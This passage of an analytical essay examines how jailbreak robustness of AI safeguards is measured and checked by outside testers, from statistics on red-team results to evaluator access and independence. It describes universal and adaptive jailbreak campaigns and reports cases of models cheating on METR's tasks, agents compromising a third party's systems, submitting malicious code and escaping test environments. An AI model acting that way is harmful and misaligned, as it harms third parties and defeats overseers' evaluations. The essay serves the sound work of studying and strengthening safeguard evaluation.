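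The grader's errors are easier to measure. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgments on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, 300 trials with no recorded success are consistent with a true success rate as high as 1.3%. The effect on universal jailbreaks could be larger. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just under the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the grader missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would score only 67%. The misses can't have been quite so even, because the group recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are somewhat doubtful. The results for Fable 5 and Sol are less doubtful, because the human check found no missed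 jailbreaks in 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

### Attackers who learn

These calculations treat attacks as random draws, but real attackers choose what to try. Timm and colleagues measured the effect of that choice by having an experienced red-teamer select 500 combinations of the same techniques. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the selected combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. A tester who had measured only the random rate would have badly underestimated the danger from an expert, and running more random trials would have made the tester more confident in that underestimate.

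This expert chose the attacks in advance. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so the attempts are not independent. If an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, and they learn enough from each failure to raise that chance by a twentieth (from 0.1% to 0.105%, and so on), they will succeed within 100 attempts about 93% of the time, compared with 10% for an attacker who learns nothing. Timm and colleagues deliberately left adaptive methods out of their test, so their limit for Fable 5 and Sol does not apply to adaptive attacks.

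The omission is serious because adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), including many whose creators had reported attack success rates near zero.

A tester can deal with this by counting whole campaigns instead of single prompts. If 30 teams each spend a week attacking the product, adapting as they go, and all of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the chance that a team succeeds within a week. This limit is more useful than 0.005% per prompt, though it looks far less impressive, because it measures the kind of attack a determined attacker would make.

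### From red-team hours to expected harm

Even a good estimate of search time does not show whether a product is safe enough. A delay of 200 hours might deter nearly everyone who wanted to do harm, or hardly anyone. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, connects search time to safety for a hypothetical developer. It covers one route to large-scale harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000 to spend.

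First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the route, and the developer keeps these from the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order and wording. The developer pays them bonuses for success and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards.

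Banning red-teamers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds hours to their total time. It decides how many hours to add by having a separate team try to get around the identity checks that stop banned users from returning.

Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent. The developer combines and extrapolates these curves to estimate E(r), the time an attacker must spend on evasion to get r requests answered.

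The developer then enters E(r) into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce the harm by slowing attackers down. Someone who makes Q requests a day to an unrestricted model reaches request r after r/Q days. With safeguards, the same person reaches request r, and the same chance of success, after r/Q + E(r) days. The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without the model, and compares the difference with its threshold T.

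In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack. With an unrestricted model, each has a 10% chance of success after 20 days and no chance before then. Half would persist for 20 days, so the expected number of successes is 0.5 a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, and only one person in ten would persist for 60, the expected number falls to 0.1. If there would be 0.02 successes a year without any AI, the safeguarded model adds 0.08, and the developer multiplies this by D to get the added harm.

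The weakest premise in this example is that one person in ten would persist. If three in ten would, the model adds 0.28 successes a year instead of 0.08, with the same safeguards and red-team results. Red-teaming cannot measure this fraction, and attempts at mass harm are too rare to supply much data. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgment for it, as they do for a and D. They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

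The model also treats attempts as independent, which stops being true when people share jailbreaks. The first attacker may need 200 hours to find one, but anyone who reads about it can use it almost immediately. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a technique the highest discoverability score if it is already public and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. Clymer and colleagues address the problem by testing continuously after release. Their red-teamers search the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, and the developer promises to bring the risk back down within a month of noticing a rise.

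Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because each attempt is slow. Anthropic would have met the deadline with Fable 5, whose suspension lasted 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. But a month would be too long for a cyberattack that takes days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. The month also begins only when the developer notices the danger, which may never happen if attackers keep a jailbreak to themselves.

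### What bounties add

A bounty gives people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of keeping it secret. It also attracts a wider range of attackers than a company could hire, and can run for as long as the product does. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists bounties as one source of the continuous warning signal that the safety case needs.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI vetted the participants and required them to keep their findings confidential. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme permanent, kept it private, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. The announcement did not include results, such as whether anyone had won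 the first prize, or how many people had tried and for how long. Readers therefore had no n to put into the rule of three. Anthropic's figure of 1,000 hours for the Fable 5 bounty is more useful because it can serve as n.

OpenAI's challenge is also strict, because a winning prompt must get the model to answer all five questions. A prompt that works on 75% of questions would be universal by FAR.AI's definition, but if its failures are random, it would succeed on all five in only 24% of tries. A participant can try again, and OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. Even so, a challenge with no winner would not show that nobody found a dangerous jailbreak.

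The size of the reward limits what an unclaimed prize can show. A red-teamer who can earn $200 an hour elsewhere has little financial reason to try for OpenAI's $50,000 prize unless they expect to succeed within about 250 hours. If they expect the search to take 1,000 hours, they will probably stay away, and the prize will go unclaimed whether the true figure is 1,000 or 10,000. But the prize is larger than the whole budget of the novice in the safety case, so someone with a working jailbreak would earn more from OpenAI than from any one such buyer, though they might still prefer to sell it several times.

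Some people who find jailbreaks never report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that prevent publication, and companies that judge the severity of reports about their own products. Researchers may also fear punishment, because testing for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has been through the reporting process as an independent researcher and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But if they are right, a lack of reports is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be if reporting were easy and safe.

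## What outside testers can see and what they have found

An outside tester's results are hard to interpret without knowing what access the tester had. If the tester finds no jailbreak, the safeguards may be strong, or the tester may have seen too little of them to search well. An ordinary attacker might have needed far longer to find a jailbreak that a tester found with inside knowledge.

### From an ordinary account to the company's files

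Access comes in roughly three kinds, and each can check some of the four kinds of claim that developers make.

| Access | A safeguard exists | The developer followed a procedure | A safeguard performs at a stated level | The remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product-only: an ordinary account | Partly | No | Can refute, rarely confirm | Can refute a premise |
| Grey-box: a view of some of the safeguards' inner working | Yes, for the layers shown | No | Yes, for the version tested | Supplies part of the evidence |
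| Deep: model internals, records and staff interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the developer's own figures | Can test the argument but not settle it |

A customer can see that something blocks harmful requests, and can disprove a claim that no jailbreak exists by finding one. But when a request fails, the customer often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate program stopped it, so an ordinary account isn't enough to check a figure like OpenAI's 94.8% recall for its biology monitor. Disputes are also hard to settle. When Anthropic rejected a hacker's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, others with access only to the product couldn't tell who was right.

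Grey-box access lets a tester see what ordinary users cannot. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its outside testers a special connection that behaved like the product but also displayed the classifiers' labels in real time and the written reasoning of the safety reasoner, the model that decides whether to block an answer. With this view, a tester can measure each layer separately and notice near misses. If an attack gets past the model and the first classifier and fails only at the last check, a customer sees only a blocked request, while a grey-box tester sees that one more weakness would have let the attack through. The tester still can't see whether the developer ran the other tests it reports.

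Checking that requires deep access to the company as well as its software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits in which auditors may examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. Each kind of access would help fill a different gap in OpenAI's published account. Auditors could use computing records to confirm or refute the 700,000 GPU hours of automated search. Governance records might show what test result would have delayed the release. Staff could explain decisions that nobody wrote down, such as why a team dropped a line of attack from its tests.

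Even with all of this, an auditor could not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor could check the evidence and reasoning, but some inputs would still rest on expert judgment, and someone with the authority to do so would have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Scales of access and of trust

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in practical detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to fill this gap, taking into account access to the model, information about it, and time.

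At AL1, the lowest level, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, and they receive minimal information. This might suit a minor update. At AL2 they receive substantial information and also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This might suit a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 gives them comprehensive information and full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the results. They believe the levels match three standards named in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes), but this is their own reading, and they expect the standards to change.

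GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, seems to be a candidate for AL3. But the levels were designed for tests of what a model can do, and they fit safeguard tests less well. Even at the lowest level of model access, an evaluator may work with a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, and with the classifiers switched off, so there are hardly any safeguards to test. "Grey-box" also has a different meaning in this scheme, where it refers to partial access to the model's internals. A safeguard tester mostly needs to see the classifiers and monitors around the model. The part of the scheme about information is more useful for safeguard tests, because it includes details of the safeguards and the results of the developer's own tests.

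Outside testers often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI reports that Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the window was short and partly because the model's output so often referred to being tested. Apollo was testing the model's own conduct, not its misuse safeguards, but a three-day search for jailbreaks would also be limited by the short window.

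Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much their readers must take on trust. At low levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company. At the top level, AAL-4, they can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers. For the leading developers, they set a near-term goal of AAL-2, in which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

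If they are right, nobody can yet carry out an audit that rules out deliberate deception, such as a company showing testers stronger safeguards than its customers get. Deeper access to the model would not by itself solve this, because a tester with AL3 access, who can inspect every number inside the model, might still have to rely on the company's word that the product on sale uses the same model.

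### The UK institute's record

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute's staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that violate the developer's policies. With the jailbreaks they found, the systems answered prohibited questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would.

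The institute also found that some safeguards were getting much better. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to develop an attack that worked on 98% of requests to the older system, and over seven hours to develop one that worked on 89% of requests to the newer system. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

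This result is better evidence that the newer system is harder to break than of how much harder it is. Each system was searched only once. If the two were equally hard to break and the chance of finding an attack stayed constant during each search, the newer one would take at least 42 times as long in about 2% of such comparisons. The improvement is therefore probably real. But if the chance of discovery was constant within each search, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to more than 1,600. The expert also broke the older system with a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. Some of the 40-fold gap may therefore reflect which weaknesses happened to be public at the time.

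Progress was also uneven. For one recent model, the institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes to find one for another category of harmful request. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some companies' systems, and some malicious requests got answers without a jailbreak. A customer with an ordinary account could find failures like these.

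The institute found almost no sign that more capable models are better at recognising attacks. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. A developer therefore can't cite a new model's greater capability as evidence that its safeguards have improved.

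The report is of little use for checking any particular company, because the institute calls the systems "Model A" and "Model B" and the companies "Provider 1" and "Provider 2". The institute says it wants to show trends, not compare developers. A hospital choosing between two products would learn that one supplier's safeguards may be ten times as hard to break as another's, but not which supplier has the stronger safeguards.

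Results on named products appeared in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acts over many steps. The safeguards of the next model in the series, GPT-5.6, can be examined more closely because the institute was not the only outsider to attack them.

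### Two accounts of GPT-5.6

Four private red-teaming firms got access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published the system card. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, using both human experts and automated methods. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as the findings came in, and reports that it had mitigated all the findings before launch.

The UK institute tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made improvements after each. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks. It often needed only hours to develop them, and some worked throughout long tasks such as finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it. On public benchmarks of offensive hacking, the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full abilities. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported,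 but the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

The firms may have had much the same experience as the institute. The two accounts appear to conflict because OpenAI reports different things about each group of testers. For the firms, it reports what became of their findings, but not how many there were, whether any was a universal jailbreak, or whether the firms expected to find more. The card's sentence about the firms would still be true if one of them had found a universal jailbreak every week and OpenAI had dealt with each in turn.

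If the institute really did find more, one possible reason is skill, though nothing published allows a comparison of its ability with that of the private firms. The institute had a long record of breaking safeguards and had worked on OpenAI's for over a year. OpenAI had announced that the institute began red-teaming the company's biological safeguards in May 2025, as continuing work not tied to any one launch. The private firms also had long relationships with OpenAI, which says that their testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next.

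The difference in access seems small. Both groups could read the safety reasoner's thinking and see the classifiers' labels. OpenAI lists one more item that only the institute received, the exact wording of its policies. A tester with that wording would know where permitted help ends and prohibited help begins, which could save time, though the firms already knew a good deal about OpenAI's categories from earlier work. The wording alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between success in every round and failure over a month.

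Timing could matter more. OpenAI dates the firms' work but not the institute's, so the institute may have tested earlier and weaker versions. But in each round after the first, the institute tested a system that OpenAI had just improved in response to the institute's attacks, and it still succeeded. If each round has the same independent chance of success, three successes in three rounds imply that the chance is at least 37%, with 95% confidence, and five in five imply at least 55%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds, but even a few successes in a row suggest that its fixes stopped particular attacks without removing the weakness that made them possible.

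The success criteria don't explain much either. To pass OpenAI's first test, the firms' attacks only had to draw prohibited output on multiple examples. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report described jailbreaks that worked nearly as well as having no safeguards. If the Institute held its GPT-5.6 attacks to a similar standard, they met a stricter test than the firms' first one, so loose criteria cannot be why it found so many jailbreaks.

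Incentives might lead testers to report fewer problems or more. A firm that hopes for more work from OpenAI has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and contract terms can limit what a firm may publish. But a red-teaming firm also sells its ability to find jailbreaks, so a long list of findings is good advertising. The institute does not need OpenAI's business, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation to get access. In both cases, the public account comes from OpenAI.

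The institute's result deserves more weight than the firms', whatever the explanation. Repeated success after repeated fixes is evidence about jailbreaks nobody has found yet, which a list of fixed jailbreaks does not provide. The institute's result indicates that, at launch, a skilled team with grey-box access could probably have found another universal cyber jailbreak within hours or days. It does not show how long an attacker with an ordinary account would have taken, since that attacker would see no classifier labels and would risk a ban. It also does not settle how robust the biology safeguards were, because OpenAI mentions no biological jailbreaks from the institute but does not say that the institute looked for any in GPT-5.6.

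### GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, OpenAI again used four private firms, and it reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. Some of the apparent improvement on GPT-5.6, where there were findings to fix, may come from a change in what counts as a finding. For Astra, OpenAI screened cyber attacks on a small part of ExploitBench before running the whole benchmark. An attack that drew several prohibited answers but failed to produce results on the benchmark could have counted as a finding in July but not in September.

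The firms may also have seen less than the testers of GPT-5.6, who could read the safety reasoner's written thinking. OpenAI describes the firms' access to Astra as feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack and does not mention the written thinking, though this may only be a shorter description of the same arrangement. OpenAI also does not say how many hours the firms spent on Astra, so the absence of findings cannot be used to set a lower limit on how long a successful search would take.

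The main thing missing from Astra's results is a second opinion. The GPT-5.6 card would have left a much more favourable impression if it had covered only the private firms. In its account of Astra's safeguard testing, OpenAI names SecureBio and mentions the four firms, but no government body. Elsewhere in Astra's card, the UK institute reports on the model's alignment and on how easily a monitor could follow its reasoning. The card contains no results from the institute on jailbreaking Astra, though a reader who noticed its name might assume it had tried, as it had with GPT-5.6. The institute may have done such tests without OpenAI publishing them.

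BioTIER, SecureBio's test of the biology safeguards, also measures how many harmless requests get through. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The 82.9% is much lower than OpenAI's own figures. In the company's refusal test, Astra safely answered 99.8% of severe biology prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, even without the monitors that protected it in SecureBio's test. The most likely reason is that SecureBio chose the requests and decided which ones deserved a refusal. Some of the 17.1% that got through may be requests that OpenAI's policy allows. They are also not all equally dangerous, as SecureBio had pointed out about the answers it got from GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the gap shows that outsiders can contribute even without finding a jailbreak. They can question which requests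 a developer's policy should allow, while the developer's own test measures whether the safeguards enforce that policy.

### Testing without an invitation

All these testers worked by arrangement with the developer. Researchers who buy an account instead have less information, but they know they are attacking the product customers use. They also choose when to test and what to publish.

Outside testers' main practical problem is that they look like attackers. OpenAI's account enforcement responds to repeated attempts to build exploits or get restricted biological help, and a careful safeguard test consists almost entirely of such attempts. The better the enforcement works, the sooner it will stop the researcher. A ban shows that enforcement exists, but it ends the test before the researcher can learn how the other safeguards perform.

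OpenAI may invite a flagged user to apply to one of its trusted access programmes. This helps a security engineer whose work has triggered the monitors, but it is less useful to someone testing the safeguards, because vetted users get a more permissive configuration and results from it would not apply to the public product.

Researchers may also worry about legal action, or about losing an account they need for other work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers create "targeted safe harbors" to protect people who test in good faith. Testers would be protected only if they followed established best practices, and the protections should not leave a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody is held responsible.

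The conditions are necessary, because otherwise anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been doing research. But they could also exclude some of the people the protection is meant for, since an established audit organisation can document that it follows best practice more easily than a lone researcher who finds a jailbreak by chance. A law that protects researchers from lawsuits also would not restore their banned accounts. Developers would have to cooperate on that, for instance by registering research accounts and telling their owners when a ban would have occurred, as Clymer and colleagues suggest for paid red-teamers. However, a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently from other accounts.

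### The risks of letting testers in

Developers can reasonably object that each outsider given special access adds to the risk of secrets leaking. A tester who learns how the classifiers work also learns how to get past them, and Charnock and colleagues point out that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked or if the tester misused it. A dishonest evaluator with access to a helpful-only model would not need a jailbreak. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally pass one company's technical secrets to another.

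In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew up a fuller list of risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, for which they consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI companies. Their seven categories of risk include theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure, stolen login credentials and persistent access. They rated how severe each risk is for six types of access, ranging from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure.

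Tests can also harm people not involved in them. OpenAI disclosed that agents running one of its cyber evaluations had compromised a third party's systems. In July 2026 a model under test at the UK institute submitted malicious code to a real software project, as the institute described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Neither case involved a tester leaking secrets. Keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the first, which happened in a developer's own evaluation.

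Hurel and colleagues argue that vague fears lead developers to restrict access more than they need to, which leaves evaluators without the information to do their work properly. They recommend ordinary computer security measures instead of refusal: giving each tester only the access the task requires, ending it on a fixed date, and planning for an eventual break-in. They assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a tester opens, and rooms at the company where testers can read documents but not take copies. They count the staff time required as a real drawback, but other industries already use many of these measures.

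The framework of Hurel and colleagues covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but leaves out government regulators, who may be able to compel access that others have to request. It also bases security on how much a tester can access, but for misuse safeguards the most dangerous access is often not the most useful. For example, an auditor could use records in a reading room to check whether OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to look for jailbreaks and how many universal jailbreaks the four firms found. The auditor would not need the model's weights or have to learn how any of the jailbreaks work.

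## Independence of outside testers

A tester is independent to the extent that the developer does not control who does the testing, what they test, when they test it, who pays them, and what they publish. Control over any of these can make the published result more favorable without anyone lying. A developer can invite a weak team, assign a strong team to its best-protected product, allow three days for a search that needs three weeks, or leave the worst findings out of its summary. Payment has a slower effect, by giving the tester a reason to want the next contract.

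Independence is different from access and competence. Someone who buys an ordinary account and tries to jailbreak the product decides all five things alone but sees almost nothing of the safeguards. An accounting firm that a regulator chose at random would be very independent but would probably fail to find a universal jailbreak. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now see a great deal from inside Anthropic and know what to look for, but they are there because Anthropic invited them.

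Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also treats expertise and independence as separate requirements. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Such ties affect whether a tester wants to please the developer, while the five points concern whether the developer could get its way with a tester who doesn't want to please it.

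### What the agreements allow

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

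METR controlled its own method, which greatly affected the result. It estimated how long a software task can be, measured by the time a person needs, before the model fails half the time. The model often cheated on the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR published both figures and called neither robust. A developer in charge of the scoring could have published only the figure it preferred.

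Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed an entire review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it redacted nothing.

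Anthropic redacted much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That is broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have had its own terms. Anthropic had not necessarily become more secretive, because a tester who sees more confidential material has more to leave out. Still, readers have to rely on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence because they can't check it themselves.

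In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This gives readers some reason to rely on METR's work, since a tester who only wanted to please Anthropic would have left the disagreement out.

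OpenAI's agreements are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for further access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete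 version of the report.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can investigate the claim but cannot yet publish it. If OpenAI declines to confirm such a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

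Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that they need OpenAI's involvement to have substantive conversations with employees it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The complaint is partly about access, but a developer that chooses which employees a tester can interview also has some control over what the tester investigates.

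### Who gets the better terms

| | Private firms on GPT-5.6 | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR inside Anthropic | Transluce inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Firms OpenAI selected | METR, by agreement | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves |
| What they test | Mainly universal jailbreaks | Software skills, by METR's method | Risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's alignment tests |
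| When | Before launch | Before launch | Continuing | Six weeks from early December |
| Who pays | Presumably OpenAI | No cash to METR | No cash to METR | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| What they publish | OpenAI published a summary | Report needed OpenAI's approval | No veto, but redactions | Own report, but redactions |
| Covers misuse safeguards | Yes | No | Not in its first report | No |

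The most independent arrangements in the table do not yet cover misuse safeguards. OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as covering "alignment and safeguards", but these safeguards are meant to stop a model from working against its developer during training and internal use, not to stop a customer from getting help with a weapon. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also concentrates on risks from companies' own use of their models. This focus is understandable after a summer in which agents escaped from test environments, but METR's presence inside Anthropic does not mean that METR has tested how easily Fable 5's classifiers can be defeated.

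The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, was the only group that tested GPT-5.6 for misuse without OpenAI funding. Among Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators, the one with SecureBio is the most likely to cover misuse, because SecureBio has expertise in biological risk. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture. It gives METR more access and broader publication rights than it gives its other evaluators.

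Publication rights are especially important for safeguards because the failures of early versions are informative. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under these terms, the assessor's own work and the contract itself are OpenAI's confidential information. The assessor needs written approval to publish, and results from any model version that OpenAI has not released are also confidential. A version with weak safeguards may never be released, so a tester who broke it would need permission to tell anyone. SecureBio's disclosure about an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI sometimes gives permission. OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red-teaming, so its contracts with the private firms may differ.

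According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of OpenAI's principles is that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for jailbreaks, which attackers could otherwise copy. But if the developer also decides when the fix is complete, it can postpone an embarrassing report until the product has changed and the findings look out of date. A fixed deadline, with extensions only for reasons the tester may publish, would protect users without letting the developer block publication.

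Developers also decide when most tests begin. Charnock, Williams and colleagues include unannounced assessments, at the evaluator's discretion, among their options. These are useful for testing misuse safeguards because a developer that knows the date could temporarily tighten its classifiers. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic would come closest to allowing unannounced tests if METR's staff examined misuse safeguards.

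### Can readers trust a tester the developer pays?

The argument that they cannot goes as follows.

1. The developer chooses the tester and supplies something the tester needs.
2. The developer benefits from favourable results.
3. A tester who reports unfavourable results may lose what the developer supplies.
4. This prospect affects what testers look for or report.
5. Readers usually cannot tell when it has.

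If a tester has a reason to avoid writing an unfavourable report, a favourable report from that tester is weak evidence that the safeguards work, but an unfavourable one is still strong evidence that they don't.

Outside testers can depend on developers for more than money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results, but some decline it. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues is worth a great deal. Even a tester who accepted neither would need access, which only the developer can give. Banning payment would therefore leave much of this dependence in place.

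Developers benefit from favourable results more when those results are published than when they stay private. A developer has good reason to want its testers to find jailbreaks before launch, because it may otherwise learn about them afterwards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Its ideal tester would search hard for jailbreaks but describe them mildly in public. If so, readers should worry less about whether paid red-teamers try hard and more about who writes the published summary.

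A tester could lose access over a bad report. Gyges points out that Anthropic can remove METR if the two fall out. OpenAI's assurance about payment applies to the current contract, and a developer can hire someone else next time without giving a reason. The risk of losing other clients may not deter a tester from hiding a jailbreak, because the clients who buy safeguard tests are mostly developers, who may not mind discretion. A jailbreak that comes to light later is also weak evidence against the tester, because an honest search could have missed it. In financial auditing, the fear of scandal did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, even though the firm had built its reputation over decades. The resulting scandal destroyed it in 2002.

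METR has given unusually direct evidence that dependence on developers affects reporting. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also let companies withdraw silently until they had approved the use of their non-public information, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

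METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to believe it. But if relationships affect a tester that takes no cash from developers and volunteers this information, they probably also affect testers that depend on developers' fees.

### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the inspected company assigns and pays the inspector comes from India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

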